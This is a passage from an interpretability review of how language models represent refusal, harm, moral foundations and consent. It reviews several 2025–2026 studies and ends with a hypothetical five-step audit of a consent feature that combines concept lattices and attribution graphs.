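A more direct test requires copies of a model from different points in its training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developer, Ai2, has released such copies. Reblitz-Richardson looked for directions that separate morally loaded texts from similar neutral ones. In one illustrative pair, a woman returns extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake in the morally loaded text, and counts her change before leaving in the neutral one.

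Texts from three collections gave three distinct directions, which span a three-dimensional "moral subspace". After 1,000 steps of pretraining, this subspace was already close to its final pretraining position, with a cosine of 0.869, and the cosine reached 0.999 at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and later training stages barely changed it.

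The refusal direction changed far more than the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson took the difference between the model's activations on requests it refused and those it accepted, and compared it with a similar harmful-versus-harmless difference in the base model. The cosine similarity was 0.155, which is low but above the 95th percentile for comparable random directions (0.070), so the base model had at most a weak precursor of the refusal direction. The paper contrasts 0.155 with 0.999, but 0.999 describes the moral subspace before fine-tuning. The fairer comparison is with 0.757, which is still much higher.

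This supports the outline of Lindsey and colleagues' account in a second model. It doesn't test their claim about particular harms, because the moral subspace comes from texts about honesty, greed and everyday conduct as well as harm.

### Judging harm and refusing a request

If fine-tuning builds refusal on top of older concepts, a model could represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found such cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmless requests that the model refused tended to lie near those for other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, they tended to lie nearer those for other refused requests. Harmful requests that the model accepted tended to lie near other harmful requests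 at the end of the instruction and nearer other accepted requests at the end of the prompt.

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and can refuse a request it doesn't represent as harmful. A formal context would therefore need separate columns for "represented as harmful" and "refused".

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. Moving activations along either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request. The researchers then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answers. Moving along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) found a similar structure in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions differed most in the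 late layers.

The causal result is less secure than the geometric one. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test, moving along the harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But with a random direction as a control and steering of matched size, the harm direction reversed no answers in Llama.

Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment asked which information each decision depends on. It used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping honest records of the employer's funds. The experiment copies activations from one request into the model's run on the other, then measures how far this moves the model along its refusal direction. It then copies only the part that lies along $k$ moral directions. The transfer is

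$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift from copying } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{shift from copying everything}}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that those $k$ directions account for the entire effect. The same calculation works for moral judgment, using a direction that separates approval from disapproval. This test used up to 16 moral directions, chosen as those along which moral and neutral texts differed most. These are the results for OLMo-3.

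| Moral directions copied | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Judgment transfer kept rising as more moral directions were copied, while refusal transfer levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction, taken from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and make little use of the broader moral information behind its judgments.

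The harm direction alone accounts for only a third of the full effect, and about 76% lies outside the 16 moral directions, so "refusal depends on harm" is still too strong a summary. The experiment doesn't identify what makes up the rest, but some of it could be features for particular crimes, like those upstream of refusal in Haiku, or differences in wording between the paired requests.

Some broader moral information may also affect refusal. Copying the three-dimensional moral subspace without its harm direction still moved refusal about half as far as copying the whole subspace, but this effect was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. In a separate test on 100 harmful requests, removing the direction for moral judgment raised refusals from 62 to 74, while removing random directions changed nothing. Moral judgment and refusal may therefore be connected in OLMo-3, though the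 judgment direction might only happen to overlap with something that controls refusal.

The sample is small for the main comparison. The study gives only one confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal. It comes from a related comparison and runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The levelling off also appeared in the first 23 pairs, but was less certain in the 19 added later. The judgment figures come from a separate set of pairs, so the table's two columns aren't based on exactly the same inputs.

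OLMo-3 is also an odd model for studying refusal, because it often doesn't refuse harmful requests. In a series of requests ranging from household budgeting to money laundering, it refused only about 17% of those at the most harmful level. The transfer scores measure movement along an internal direction, which doesn't necessarily change what the model does.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions at layer 12 produced a transfer of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, while copying the harm direction alone produced 0.59 for refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on much of the same moral information as its judgments. A broader set of harm directions didn't explain this, since four of them captured no more of the relevant moral directions than four directions built from positive and negative sentiment.

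The contrast between the models depends partly on the layer. The table for OLMo-3 comes from layer 16, where refusal and judgment differ by 0.42. At layer 12, which was used for the comparison with Llama, OLMo-3 scored 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a difference of only 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 because Llama's refusal seems to be determined before layer 16, but acknowledges that other layers would have been defensible.

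Results from the other two models don't show which pattern is more common. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal transfer was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal used less moral information than judgment. In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction resembled the harm direction more than the rest of the moral subspace. This evidence is only correlational because the copying experiment did not include this model.

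An auditor therefore can't assume that a model uses the same harm concept to make moral judgments and to refuse requests. Finding the features behind a model's judgments of scenarios might reveal much of what drives refusal in Llama but miss most of it in OLMo-3. To audit refusals, one would have to trace back from the refusal itself and test the resulting features on requests where harm and refusal don't match, such as the harmless question about detecting a bomb.

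## How far moral concepts and consent break down into simpler parts

Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgement has one basic part or several, and researchers can look inside a language model for the structure each view implies.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, is an example of the first view. It lists five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together.

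On the rival view, which Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray call the theory of dyadic morality, every moral judgement is about an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes perceived wrongness as a function of

$$\text{intentionality} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{causality},$$

with multiplication as a placeholder for whatever the exact rule is. If any factor is zero, so is the product. Smashing a rock isn't wrong because a rock can't suffer. Wrongness is then roughly a conjunction, like consent on the simple account of agreement, information and freedom. When people condemn an act that has no obvious victim, the theory holds that they perceive a diffuse one, such as society.

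In a concept lattice, the dyadic theory would place every wrong under perceived harm, while Moral Foundations Theory allows wrongs that fall under sanctity or loyalty but not harm. Cases alone can hardly decide between the theories, because a defender of the dyadic theory can always classify a wrong as harmful by citing a victim that only the person judging perceives.

### Five foundations in fourteen models

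Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral foundations in base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation. In one scenario for care, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. About 200 more scenarios describe people breaking a social convention. To get a direction for each foundation at each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the convention scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios.

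They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher along its direction than non-moral posts. The labelled posts scored higher in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, so some of this structure comes from pretraining alone. But the separation is weak. Given one post of each kind, the authority direction ranks them correctly about 61% of the time in a typical base model, and the loyalty direction about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even these figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

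To find narrower parts, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on four of the models. They ranked each layer's features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors to the foundation's direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, similarity for the top ten features peaked at layer 19 in the base model and layer 15 in the instruction-tuned one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, similarity started high at layer 3, dipped in the middle and peaked at layer 23. In Qwen3-30B, it stayed mostly low until a sharp rise at layer 39. The models therefore have no common depth at which moral features are clearest. The depth also depends on the measure, since the Reddit posts separated mainly in the last few layers of the instruction-tuned Llama, well after feature similarity peaked.

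Yu and colleagues report that care in this Llama model splits into features for physical suffering and emotional distress. The label for physical suffering fits, since that feature is most active on graphic accounts of suffering and atrocity. But the feature they cite for emotional distress appears in their appendix under authority, labelled as a feature for organisational management systems. The appendix does divide care by topic, with features for collective tragedies, pollution, online safety and disease prevention. Some of the other features look less moral, such as an "authority" feature that responds to mentions of assistants and their job titles, and a "fairness" feature that responds to the quality of evidence in scientific studies.

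None of this shows that the model builds care out of these features. A high cosine means that two vectors point in similar directions. Both vectors come from the same layer, so the feature can't have produced the direction. The direction is also an average over many scenarios. If half the care scenarios activate a feature for mockery and the other half a feature for injury, the average will resemble both features, even if no scenario activates both. Mockery and injury would then be kinds of care violation (inclusion) rather than conditions that have to hold together.

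Steering is a causal test of a different claim, that these directions affect the model's answers. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the residual stream, at up to 20% of the stream's usual length, and scored the model's answers to a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, at the best layer for each, the score for that foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.41 in the base model and 1.42 after instruction tuning, which means full-strength steering raised the score by about 0.08 and 0.28 points. Instruction tuning raised the slope from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but cut it to between a half and a quarter of its base-model value in the Qwen models.

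Pushing along the sum of the ten most similar SAE features had a larger effect in 17 of 20 cases, although in the instruction-tuned Llama it lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by up to 3.45 percentage points. These features can clearly change the model's answers. But they were chosen because they point toward care, so their sum does too, and the experiment partly repeats the one with the direction itself. Testing whether care depends on the suffering feature would require suppressing that feature on a text about suffering and checking whether the care direction weakens in later layers.

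### What the foundations share

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the overlap between the directions for six moral foundations, the sixth being liberty, in three base models from Ai2. For each foundation, a linear probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from closely matched neutral ones, and the probe's weights gave the direction. If the model had only a single detector for moral content, the six directions would coincide and their average cosine would be 1, whereas unrelated directions would average about 0.

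In the middle layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average was about 0.26, and every pair was positive. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson built directions for six non-moral concepts in the same way, and their average was 0.013.

The control is less demanding than it looks because its six concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have no obvious connection to one another, whereas the six foundations are all branches of one subject. Six kinds of food or six sports would make a fairer comparison, and they might share a component too. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that the shared component could be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to have more of it than neutral ones.

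Some evidence points to even more general components. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) compared pairs of phrases that differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, with pairs that differ by another standard, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. In each of 14 models, they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one, and measured how much the model's verdict changed. They had already selected the ten heads in each model whose effects differed most between moral and neutral pairs.

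Those heads contributed about the same share for prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence as for morality. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it ended in "is". Without the word "morally", the heads also contributed as much for winning or losing a raffle as for these other standards. Nobody wrongs the person who loses a raffle, so the heads' contribution requires neither the dyadic theory's intentional agent nor a moral foundation.

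The models represent which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues asked which of five standards each phrase was a matter of, the models' top choice matched the human annotators' answer for 81–92% of prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. But this information had little effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models they tested, removing the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by only 2–11%.

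The SAE features that separated moral from neutral prompts in Liga and colleagues' study of one Llama model were mostly detecting the word "morally". Their average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word changed from "morally" to "typically", and on neutral prompts it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" became the last word. A lattice built from SAE features could have the same fault, though Yu and colleagues' features may not, because their scenarios don't end in that word.

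The SAEs also lost most of the difference between the two phrases in a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, assuming no difference was more accurate, on average, than using the SAE's reconstruction for 13 of the 14 SAEs. A table built from these features could easily have nearly identical rows for comforting a child and mocking a child.

### Two geometries compared

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson found moral foundations theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest p-value Reblitz-Richardson's test could produce was 0.10, too high to reject chance at the usual 0.05 level. Still, there was hardly any difference to detect in the published cosines for layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, which average 0.265 for pairs within the theory's groups and 0.260 for pairs across them. The theory's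 split did not rank above fourth of the ten at any layer.

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, base and instruction-tuned, 7B to 70B | 3 base models from one developer, 1B and 7B |
| Contrast for each direction | breaches of social convention | matched neutral sentences |
| Loyalty and authority | very close in all 14 models | the closest pair at layer 7 of the 1B model |
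| Sanctity | far from the others in 12 of 14 models | in a cluster with care at 10 of 16 layers of the 1B model |
| The theory's two groups | no sign of them | no sign of them |
| Main conclusion | several separable dimensions, which supports pluralism | distinct directions with a shared component |

The two studies agree about loyalty and authority but not about sanctity. One reason may be that they use different contrasts. Subtracting breaches of convention removes what moral and conventional wrongs have in common, while subtracting neutral sentences leaves it in.

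The choice of sentences may matter even more. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the six directions for OLMo-2 7B from an independent set of scenarios that psychologists had validated. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations built from the original sentences by the same method had an average cosine of 0.41. The new set had only five scenarios per foundation, so noise must explain part of this difference, but an auditor who finds a "care direction" should try to find it again with other texts.

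Yu and colleagues take separable directions as support for pluralism over the dyadic theory, which reduces morality to harm. Separable directions can't settle this, because two kinds of harm, such as assault and fraud, could also have separate directions. A better test would be to find a direction for perceived harm and remove it. The dyadic theory would be favoured if this also removed a model's disapproval of desecrating a grave, and pluralism if only the disapproval of assault faded.

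### Dilemmas and their two foundations

A dilemma sets one foundation against another, so it tests more directly whether moral representations combine. Reblitz-Richardson used 20 short scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one scenario for care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences, which gave 15 dilemma directions.

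The membership score measures how much of a dilemma direction lies in the plane that its two foundation directions span. If all the vectors have length 1, the score is

$$S = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2abc}{1 - c^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the dilemma direction's cosines with the two foundations, and $c$ is the cosine between the foundations. Suppose the nurse's dilemma has a cosine of 0.27 with both care and authority, and these have a cosine of 0.26 with each other. Adding the squares gives 0.146, but that counts the part that care and authority share twice. The full formula gives

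$$S = \frac{0.0729 + 0.0729 - 0.0379}{0.9324} \approx 0.116.$$

The actual average was 0.118, taking each pair at its best layer. A score of 1 would mean that the dilemma direction is exactly a weighted sum of its two foundation directions. A score of 0.118 means it is about 70 degrees from their plane.

A random direction would score about 0.001, but this baseline is too easy to beat because all moral directions overlap somewhat. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also projected each dilemma onto the planes of foundations it doesn't involve, such as loyalty and sanctity for the nurse's dilemma. That gave 0.044, so the foundations a dilemma involves explain 2.7 times as much as the others. Averaging over all layers instead of picking the best one gave scores of 0.091 and 0.039, a ratio of 2.3. The pattern also held in the 7B model.

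The dilemma directions partly overlap with the directions for their own foundations, but about 88% of each one lies outside them. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the conflict itself. It could also reflect style, since the dilemmas are brief stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style helps to separate the two sets of directions.

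Noise is another possible explanation. Each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs in a 2,048-dimensional space, and Reblitz-Richardson counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with versions from resampled data exceeded 0.7. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 share only 49% of their variance. Even a dilemma made entirely of its two foundations could therefore score well below 1.

A useful control would be stories in which one act violates both foundations without the two conflicting, such as a nurse breaking protocol in a way that leaves the patient in pain. If these stories left the same remainder, it would not be specific to dilemmas.

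The two foundations contributed almost equally to the part inside the plane, with an average share of 0.486 for one of them. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents the tension before any verdict. But the probe only had to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, which didn't require favouring either foundation, whatever verdict the model would have given.

### Consent when a customer is deceived

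Consent isn't one of the moral foundations, and nobody appears to have published a feature lattice or a traced circuit for it in a language model. Some of Liga and colleagues' moral pairs depend on consent, but their main results combine these with pairs about harm, honesty and property. The most direct evidence about consent comes from models' answers.

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) gave eight models an experiment that the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers had run on people. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk says the item is a bicycle when it is a camera. This is an essential lie because it concerns what the item is. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but falsely says that the purchase earns points. This is a material lie because it concerns a term that matters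 to the customer's decision.

Each model answered as 202 invented people, in separate sessions that each contained only one version. It rated, from 1 to 7, how much the lie mattered to the customer and whether the customer had consented.

| Average rating | Essential lie | Material lie |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered, people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered, models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
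| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about points mattered more but left more consent intact. Legal doctrine holds that a material lie cancels consent, so a model that only repeated textbooks probably wouldn't show this pattern. Seven of the eight models showed it for consent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the two lies about equally. If each model independently had a 50% chance of agreeing with people, at least seven would agree about 3.5% of the time, but the models aren't independent because they learned from much of the same text.

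If these models used "consent" to mean something that strictly requires accurate information of every kind, they would give both lies the lowest rating, because both customers were misinformed. The models' ratings were much closer to that than people's were. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models stricter about consent. The averages alone don't show how strict the models are. An average of 2.42 could mean that ratings were 2 or 3 in most sessions, or that they were 1 in 76% of sessions and 7 in the other 24%. In the second case, the customer's ignorance would rule out consent completely in most sessions and not at all in the rest.

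Representing the difference between the two lies requires splitting the consent table's single "informed" column into one for knowing what the thing is and another for knowing the terms. If a rating above the midpoint of 4 counts as consent, people's ratings imply that the customer who was wrong about the points consented and the one who was wrong about the item did not. Knowing the terms is therefore not necessary for consent, but knowing what the thing is may be. The models' ratings imply that neither customer consented, so both kinds of knowledge could be necessary. Models and people still rank the two cases in the same order, and the implications would match if the threshold for the models were 2.25.

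Another of Arbel's experiments tests whether models distinguish consent from being bound by a contract. A shop promises a customer that there are no fees, but the fine print allows a $2.99 fee for each payment. All eight models gave their highest rating to how likely a court was to enforce the fee, a lower one to whether the customer had consented to it, and the lowest to whether it was fair. People's ratings followed the same order. So models don't seem to infer consent just from someone being legally bound.

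The experiment with the two lies doesn't include an honest sale for comparison, so it can't show how much either lie lowers the rating. It also leaves out the other conditions of consent. Asking the same models about an honest sale, and about one in which the customer knows everything but buys under threat, would show whether freedom from pressure is more necessary to their concept of consent than information.

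## Testing a lattice against a circuit when auditing a value concept

A concept lattice can show which earlier features accompany a model's consent feature, and a circuit can show which of them help activate it, so an audit could use both. The five-step audit below is an illustration with invented results. It isn't a published protocol, although researchers have tried most of its parts on other concepts.

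Suppose an auditor has found a feature in layer 14 of a model that seems to respond to consent. The auditor wants to know whether the feature depends on agreement, information and freedom from pressure, or on something that usually comes with them, such as the last sentence of a standard hospital form.

### Step 1: write scenarios that differ in one condition

The auditor describes the same operation many times, varying four things: whether the patient agrees, whether the surgeon explains the risks, whether the patient is free of pressure, and whether the text quotes the form's last sentence. This gives 16 combinations, 32 pairs of which differ in exactly one respect. In one pair, a patient who knows the risks agrees freely in one text and agrees because of a relative's threat in the other. If the consent feature is equally active on both, pressure does not affect it in that setting.

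The full set includes combinations that hospital records rarely contain, such as surgery after an informed, free refusal. The consent table in the second section had false implications until it included a refusal.

Each scenario also needs many wordings, because a lattice built from single texts contains many closed sets that arise by chance. If a layer had 10,000 features, each active on a random 5% of texts, two texts would share about 25 features (10,000 × 0.05²). Almost certainly no third text would have all 25, so every pair of texts would be a closed set. Four texts would share only 0.06 features on average, so hardly any set of four would be closed. Whether a later feature passed a closure test would depend mostly on how many texts it was active on. The auditor therefore writes 20 wordings of each scenario, or 320 texts in total.

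### Step 2: build one table per layer

The auditor runs the model on all 320 texts and makes a table for each layer, with a row for each of the 16 scenarios and a column for each of that layer's transcoder features. A cross means that the feature was active somewhere in the text in at least 16 of the scenario's 20 wordings, which would almost never happen with a random feature like those above. Per-layer transcoders work better here than a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which is more likely to skip steps.

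Counting a feature as present if it is active anywhere in the text loses some information. If a patient agrees to the anaesthetic but refuses the operation, an agreement feature may still be active, and the table would have a cross for agreement.

### Step 3: test whether the later feature's extent is closed

The auditor lists the scenarios on which the layer-14 feature is active and finds their closure in the layer-9 table. If the closure adds no scenarios, a conjunction of layer-9 features describes the layer-14 feature on this sample. Zhang and colleagues also require the scenarios to share at least one layer-9 feature. Otherwise, a layer-14 feature active on every scenario could pass with no layer-9 feature to describe it.

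Suppose layer 9 has one feature for each of the four things that vary. Here are three possible results for the layer-14 feature.

| The layer-14 feature is active when | Scenarios | Shared layer-9 features | Scenarios in the closure | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three conditions of consent hold | 2 | agreement, information, freedom | 2 | yes |
| the text quotes the form | 8 | form | 8 | yes |
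| at least two of the three conditions hold | 8 | none | 16 | no |

The second feature passes although it has nothing to do with consent, so the auditor has to read the list of shared features as well as the verdict. The third fails even though a single threshold unit could compute it from the same layer-9 features, so failure means only that no conjunction of that layer's features fits.

Repeating the test at every layer shows where a description first becomes available. If layer 4 has a feature for agreement but none for information or freedom, the closure of the first feature's extent at that layer is all eight scenarios with agreement. By layer 9 the closure has shrunk to the correct two. If layer 12 has a consent feature, the extent is closed again, but that single column is enough to close it, so the result gives no evidence about the concept's parts.

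A layer-14 feature can depend on the output of any earlier layer, so the auditor should also combine the earlier tables into one wide table. Adding columns can make an open set closed but never the reverse, so a set is more likely to pass with the wide table, including by chance.

### Step 4: trace the feature

The closure test gives the auditor a list of candidate features. An attribution graph of the kind Ameisen and colleagues introduced shows the size and sign of each candidate's contribution on one text. It also shows contributions from features missing from the list.

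The auditor should trace the two scenarios with valid consent and the six that lack exactly one condition. The consent feature may be inactive on those six, so the target of each trace should be the feature's value before the threshold, which exists even when the feature is inactive. With three wordings of each scenario, this makes 24 graphs.

The graph can disagree with the table. If the table lists agreement, information and freedom as the shared features of consent, but the graph's edge from freedom to consent is close to zero, freedom may be influencing consent by another route, or the model may not be using it.

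### Step 5: intervene on each part

Noising and denoising are two ways to test a part in the original model. Noising starts from a text with valid consent and replaces the part's activation with its value from a text that lacks the condition. Denoising starts from a text that lacks the conditions and inserts the activation from the text with valid consent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the choice matters. If C needs both A and B, noising either one has an effect, but denoising one alone does nothing because the other is still missing. If either A or B is enough for C, the pattern reverses.

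In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify connections by whether noising, denoising or both find them. They label those that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER, meaning that the inputs contribute separately to a sum. They tested these labels on GPT-2 small with tasks such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. The OR connections mostly came from components with the same function, which suggests that they were backups, while the AND connections joined different functions. The labels are reliable only if both searches keep a similar number of connections, because a larger noising circuit makes some ADDER connections look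 like AND.

For consent, this classification can be wrong in a way that the lattice would reveal. The consent neuron from the first section needs all three conditions, while the altered version needs only two. In both, noising a single part has an effect, and denoising a single part in a text with none of them has no effect, so both look like AND. Removing two parts at a time would expose the difference, because only the altered neuron's output would fall further. Step 3, where "at least two of the three" was not closed, would also expose it.

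The auditor also needs a control, because suppressing almost any features can weaken a result. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) compared features chosen for their meaning with random sets that had the same number of features in each layer. In three of the four subject areas, the random sets suppressed the model's original answer more than the chosen ones did, but they rarely changed it to a particular alternative. So if a consent feature weakens when the auditor suppresses "freedom from pressure", that alone is poor evidence that the model uses the second feature to compute the first. The evidence is stronger if inserting "freedom from pressure" while the model processes a text about a threat activates the consent feature, and inserting random features doesn't.

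### Four possible outcomes

| Extent closed in an earlier layer? | Do the suspected parts affect the feature? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The model uses these parts, and they behave as a conjunction on this sample. |
| yes | no | There is order without cause: something else produces the feature. |
| no | yes | There is cause without order: the parts inhibit, add up or replace one another. |
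| no | no | The real inputs are missing from the table. |

A lattice can order two features even when neither causes the other, because both may depend on an earlier feature. Suppose every surgeon in the sample explains the risks by answering the patient's questions. A layer-5 feature for question-and-answer conversations activates an information feature in layer 9 and, by a separate route, the "consent" feature in layer 14. The information and consent features are active on the same eight scenarios, so the extent is closed. But suppressing the information feature leaves the consent feature unchanged, while suppressing the conversation feature weakens both. The auditor can then predict that the model will miss consent when a patient learns the risks from a letter.

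Before settling on this explanation, the auditor should suppress all the suspected parts together, in case they back each other up.

When one feature inhibits another, the circuit can contain a causal link that doesn't appear in the lattice's order. Suppose layer 9 has features for agreement and for pressure, but none for freedom from pressure. The agreement feature activates the consent feature and the pressure feature inhibits it, so the consent feature is active on the four scenarios with agreement and no pressure. Those four scenarios share only the agreement feature, so their closure contains all eight scenarios with agreement, including the four with threats. The pressure feature isn't among the shared features because it is inactive on all four consent scenarios, but suppressing it in a text about a threat activates the consent feature.

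A column for "pressure feature inactive" would close this set. But adding such a column for every feature would be a mistake, because most features are inactive on any given text and the extra columns would close many sets by accident. The auditor can instead use the graph to add these columns only for features with a strong negative edge.

### Thresholds, samples and texts that look like tests

A single cross can change the result of the closure test. Suppose the agreement feature is active in only 15 of the 20 wordings of one valid-consent scenario, one short of the cutoff, and so gets no cross for that scenario. The two valid scenarios now share only information and freedom. Their closure grows from two scenarios to four because it now includes the two refusals that are informed and free, and the result becomes "not closed". The auditor should repeat the test with several cutoffs and distrust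 any result that holds at only one.

The audit may also miss whether a feature depends on the patient's capacity to decide, because the patient is an alert adult in all 320 texts. A feature that requires capacity would have the same extent and closure as one that doesn't, and possibly the same graph. Varying capacity too would double the number of scenarios to 32.

Similar short stories that all end in "Did the patient consent?" also look like an exam. If the model has a feature for exam questions, it would be active on every row. Because a column full of crosses never changes a closure, the lattice would not show that the consent feature depended on the exam feature. Liga and colleagues had a related problem with features that mostly detected the word "morally" in their prompts. To check for this, the auditor could rewrite some scenarios as ward notes, emails and court judgments, then repeat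 the tracing and interventions on them. If the parts matter only in the exam version, the audit has described only how the model handles exams.

### Grouping circuit features by how they respond

Several methods already combine a circuit with a comparison across prompts. Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting starts from the attribution graph for one prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model then writes four or five related prompts with a similar structure, and the method records where in these prompts each feature from the graph is most active.

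Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on words such as "is" just before a particular answer is a "say X" feature. A feature with diffuse activity represents a relationship, and most of the rest represent broader concepts. Features with the same role and name form a group. A concept lattice similarly puts two attributes with identical extents on the same circle, but probe prompting also uses the position of the activity.

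For the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a version made by hand. This comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the groups, because the hand-made version contained only 21 features and both scores count everything outside the groups as unexplained.

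Swapping one entity for another is a better test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the feature groups for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether Gemma 2 (2B) named the second state's capital. With Texas as the target, the swap worked for 40 of 49 states using their groups, 38 using the human-labelled groups, and none using matched random features. The human labels covered only Texas, so the test did not fully compare the two kinds of groups.

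The success rate was 72.8% across all pairs of states, 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. Matched random features reached at most 7.6%. These are best-case figures because each swap could use any of seven combinations of groups, and the researchers searched for a strength that worked. They treated the random features the same way. Attention could change during the swaps, which makes a success more convincing than one with frozen attention.

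All four subjects are two-step facts. Birardi and Paulo didn't measure how much the groups depend on the rules' thresholds. They suggest that "near-miss" probes, which differ minimally from the original prompt, would discriminate better than their current ones. The scenarios in step 1 are near-miss probes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by function. For each pair of features, they measure how similar the words that drive them are ($a$) and how similar their effects on the output are ($c$), set negative values to zero, and combine the two as

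$$\frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

The score is high only if both similarities, $a$ and $c$, are high. Features for pressure and for freedom from pressure might respond to the same words about a relative, giving $a = 0.9$, but push the answer in opposite directions. That makes both $c$ and the score zero, so the method tends to put the features in separate groups. This is useful in an audit of consent because their effects would partly cancel if they were grouped together.

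On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 (8B) gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Suppressing a group for Dallas and Texas lowered that probability to 52.7%, and suppressing an inhibitory group raised it to 98.4%. Most groups had little effect by themselves. This experiment grouped ordinary neurons, and the researchers chose the number of groups by hand.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5 mini groups the features, starting with the 50 most influential. It then assigns the others in batches and revises the result. Its instructions require it to separate features for a concept from those that promote or suppress the corresponding word. Each group's name must have fewer than five words and cover at most two concepts, so "agreed under threat without knowing the risks" would not be allowed.

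### Training a network to follow a lattice

Another approach is to build the order into the network. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*. In their formal context, the objects are classes such as "cat" and the attributes are properties such as "whiskers". They train early parts of the network to predict the attributes and class groups of general concepts, and later parts to predict those of specific ones.

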